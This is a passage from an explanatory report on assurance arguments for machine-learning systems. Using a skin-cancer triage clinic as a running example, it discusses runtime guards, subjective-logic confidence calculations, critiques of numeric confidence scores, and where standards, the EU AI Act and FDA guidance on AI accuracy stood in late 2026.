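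At the clinic, a short program could refer every patient who reports that the lesion bleeds or has grown, whatever the classifier's answer. If 70% of melanoma patients report one of these signs, the classifier can cause at most 30% of them to be sent home, even if it fails completely. Excluding dermatologists' errors, the overall risk in the formula then falls from 17.5% to 13%. The clinic would need separate evidence that patients report these signs reliably, and more dermatologists for the extra referrals.

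Such guards are not always available. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard for a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which requires machine learning. They therefore expect most systems to combine guards with some direct evidence about the AI. The clinic also needs both, because its guard does not help with melanomas that cause no symptoms.

#### Subjective logic

Other researchers calculate confidence in a whole argument using subjective logic, which splits confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns these three values to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence. For each link, reviewers state how likely the conclusion is if the premise is true and if it is false. An assumption can stay visible as a condition all the way up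 the argument tree, or the calculation can absorb it into a single figure. Keeping it visible seems safer for a reviewer, because an absorbed assumption is easy to forget.

Herd and Heinemann update these opinions while the system runs. They tested the method in a driving simulator on a traffic cone detector that had found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in earlier tests. These counts gave a belief of 0.956 in the detector's performance, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then added some uncertainty about the quality of the data. The simulated car checked ten camera frames at a time, and a frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance.

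Ten frames without violations raise belief in the detector slightly. If two of the ten are violations, belief in a violation is 2/12, or 17%, and the method shifts a proportional share of belief in the detector to disbelief. Adding eight successes and two failures to the original counts would have lowered the expected success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The designers wanted the method to react quickly to danger, and they acknowledge that the update is not Bayesian. In the simulation, belief dropped when the detector missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others, and then recovered slowly.

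This method can give a useful warning, but it has no proven limit on false alarms, unlike the clinic's betting test. It also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful for images from one drive. The simulator provided the true position of every cone, whereas the clinic has to pay for each confirmed diagnosis.

#### Can a number for confidence mislead?

Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in an argument, and found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. One problem is that averaging can hide a gap. If the clinic is 99% confident about 19 of 20 equally important hazards but only 10% confident about the last, the average is still about 95%. Another is that the result may barely change when confidence in something crucial falls sharply. In one published example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete dropped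 from 85% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

There was also little evidence that such methods work in practice. In the one experiment that Graydon and Holloway found, 31 master's students judged example arguments on a five-point scale. The method's results typically differed from the students' judgements by about one point, and the researchers had tuned the method on the same data.

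Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate numbers only after reviewers have found the argument logically sound and dealt with every specific objection to it. At that stage, reviewers would reject a hazard whose confidence was only 10%. This is a fair answer for obvious gaps, but the protection comes from the reviewers, not the number. If confidence in the last hazard were 70%, reviewers might let it pass, and the average would be almost 98%. The clinic should therefore report the lowest confidence next to the total.

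Leaving out numbers can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which officials took "fair chance" to mean different things. But before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers trusted numerical risk estimates over engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports considerable doubt among practitioners that anyone can calculate a reliable absolute probability for a safety case. It still uses Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, because comparing two versions of an argument can be useful even if neither total is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves argued in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can capture confidence. For the clinic, the 85% is mainly useful for showing where the doubt lies. Ten of the 15 points of doubt come from sampling error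 and uncertainty about whether twelve weeks represent a year, so a longer trial would help more than another check of the software.

### Standards and law at the end of 2026

No standard or law discussed here legally requires developers to provide a provable guarantee. The most specific document is DIN SPEC 92005, a voluntary specification on uncertainty in machine learning that the German standards institute DIN (2024) published in March 2024. Its requirements and recommendations have separate headings for statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence and integration into the system, but none for proofs or coverage guarantees. One of its worked examples is an uncertainty wrapper for traffic signs.

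ISO/IEC registered a project for an international counterpart, TS 25223, in August 2024 and still listed it at that early stage in May 2026. BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, which presents the original proposal, gives the need for "objectively verifiable criteria" as one reason for including requirements. A guarantee with raw counts would suit that aim well, though the proposal doesn't call for one.

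ISO/IEC 25059 is broader. It defines qualities for specifying and evaluating AI systems, and takes into account that these systems learn and that their outputs vary. The first edition dates from 2023, and voting on a draft of the second had closed by June 2026, according to ISO. The standard supplies a vocabulary for requirements, but the clinic would still have to choose its own error limits and confidence levels.

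Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, to perform consistently throughout their life, and to state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance after release. Neither article sets a confidence level or requires a proof. Solozobov writes that monitoring rules of this kind assume access to outcomes, which may arrive months after the decision.

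These duties do not yet apply in full. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the amendment also postponed the section that defines them. In practice, the monitoring duty therefore seems to start on the same dates. The clinic's classifier would most likely fall under the later one.

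Medical device rules already apply. European law requires makers to evaluate a device clinically before sale and to monitor it afterwards. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and by patient subgroup. The agency also lets makers seek advance approval for planned changes to a model if they describe how they will test those changes. The clinic's recalibration rule could form part of such a plan. These rules fit the clinic's case more closely than the AI Act does, but the guidance does not require a proven bound, and a confidence interval may rest on an approximation.

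Developers also have no official European definition of "appropriate" accuracy. The AI Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which the Commission requested in 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard by then, on quality management. Until the others appear, each developer has to justify its own accuracy level. A binomial bound with a documented sample is one of the few justifications that an outsider can recalculate.
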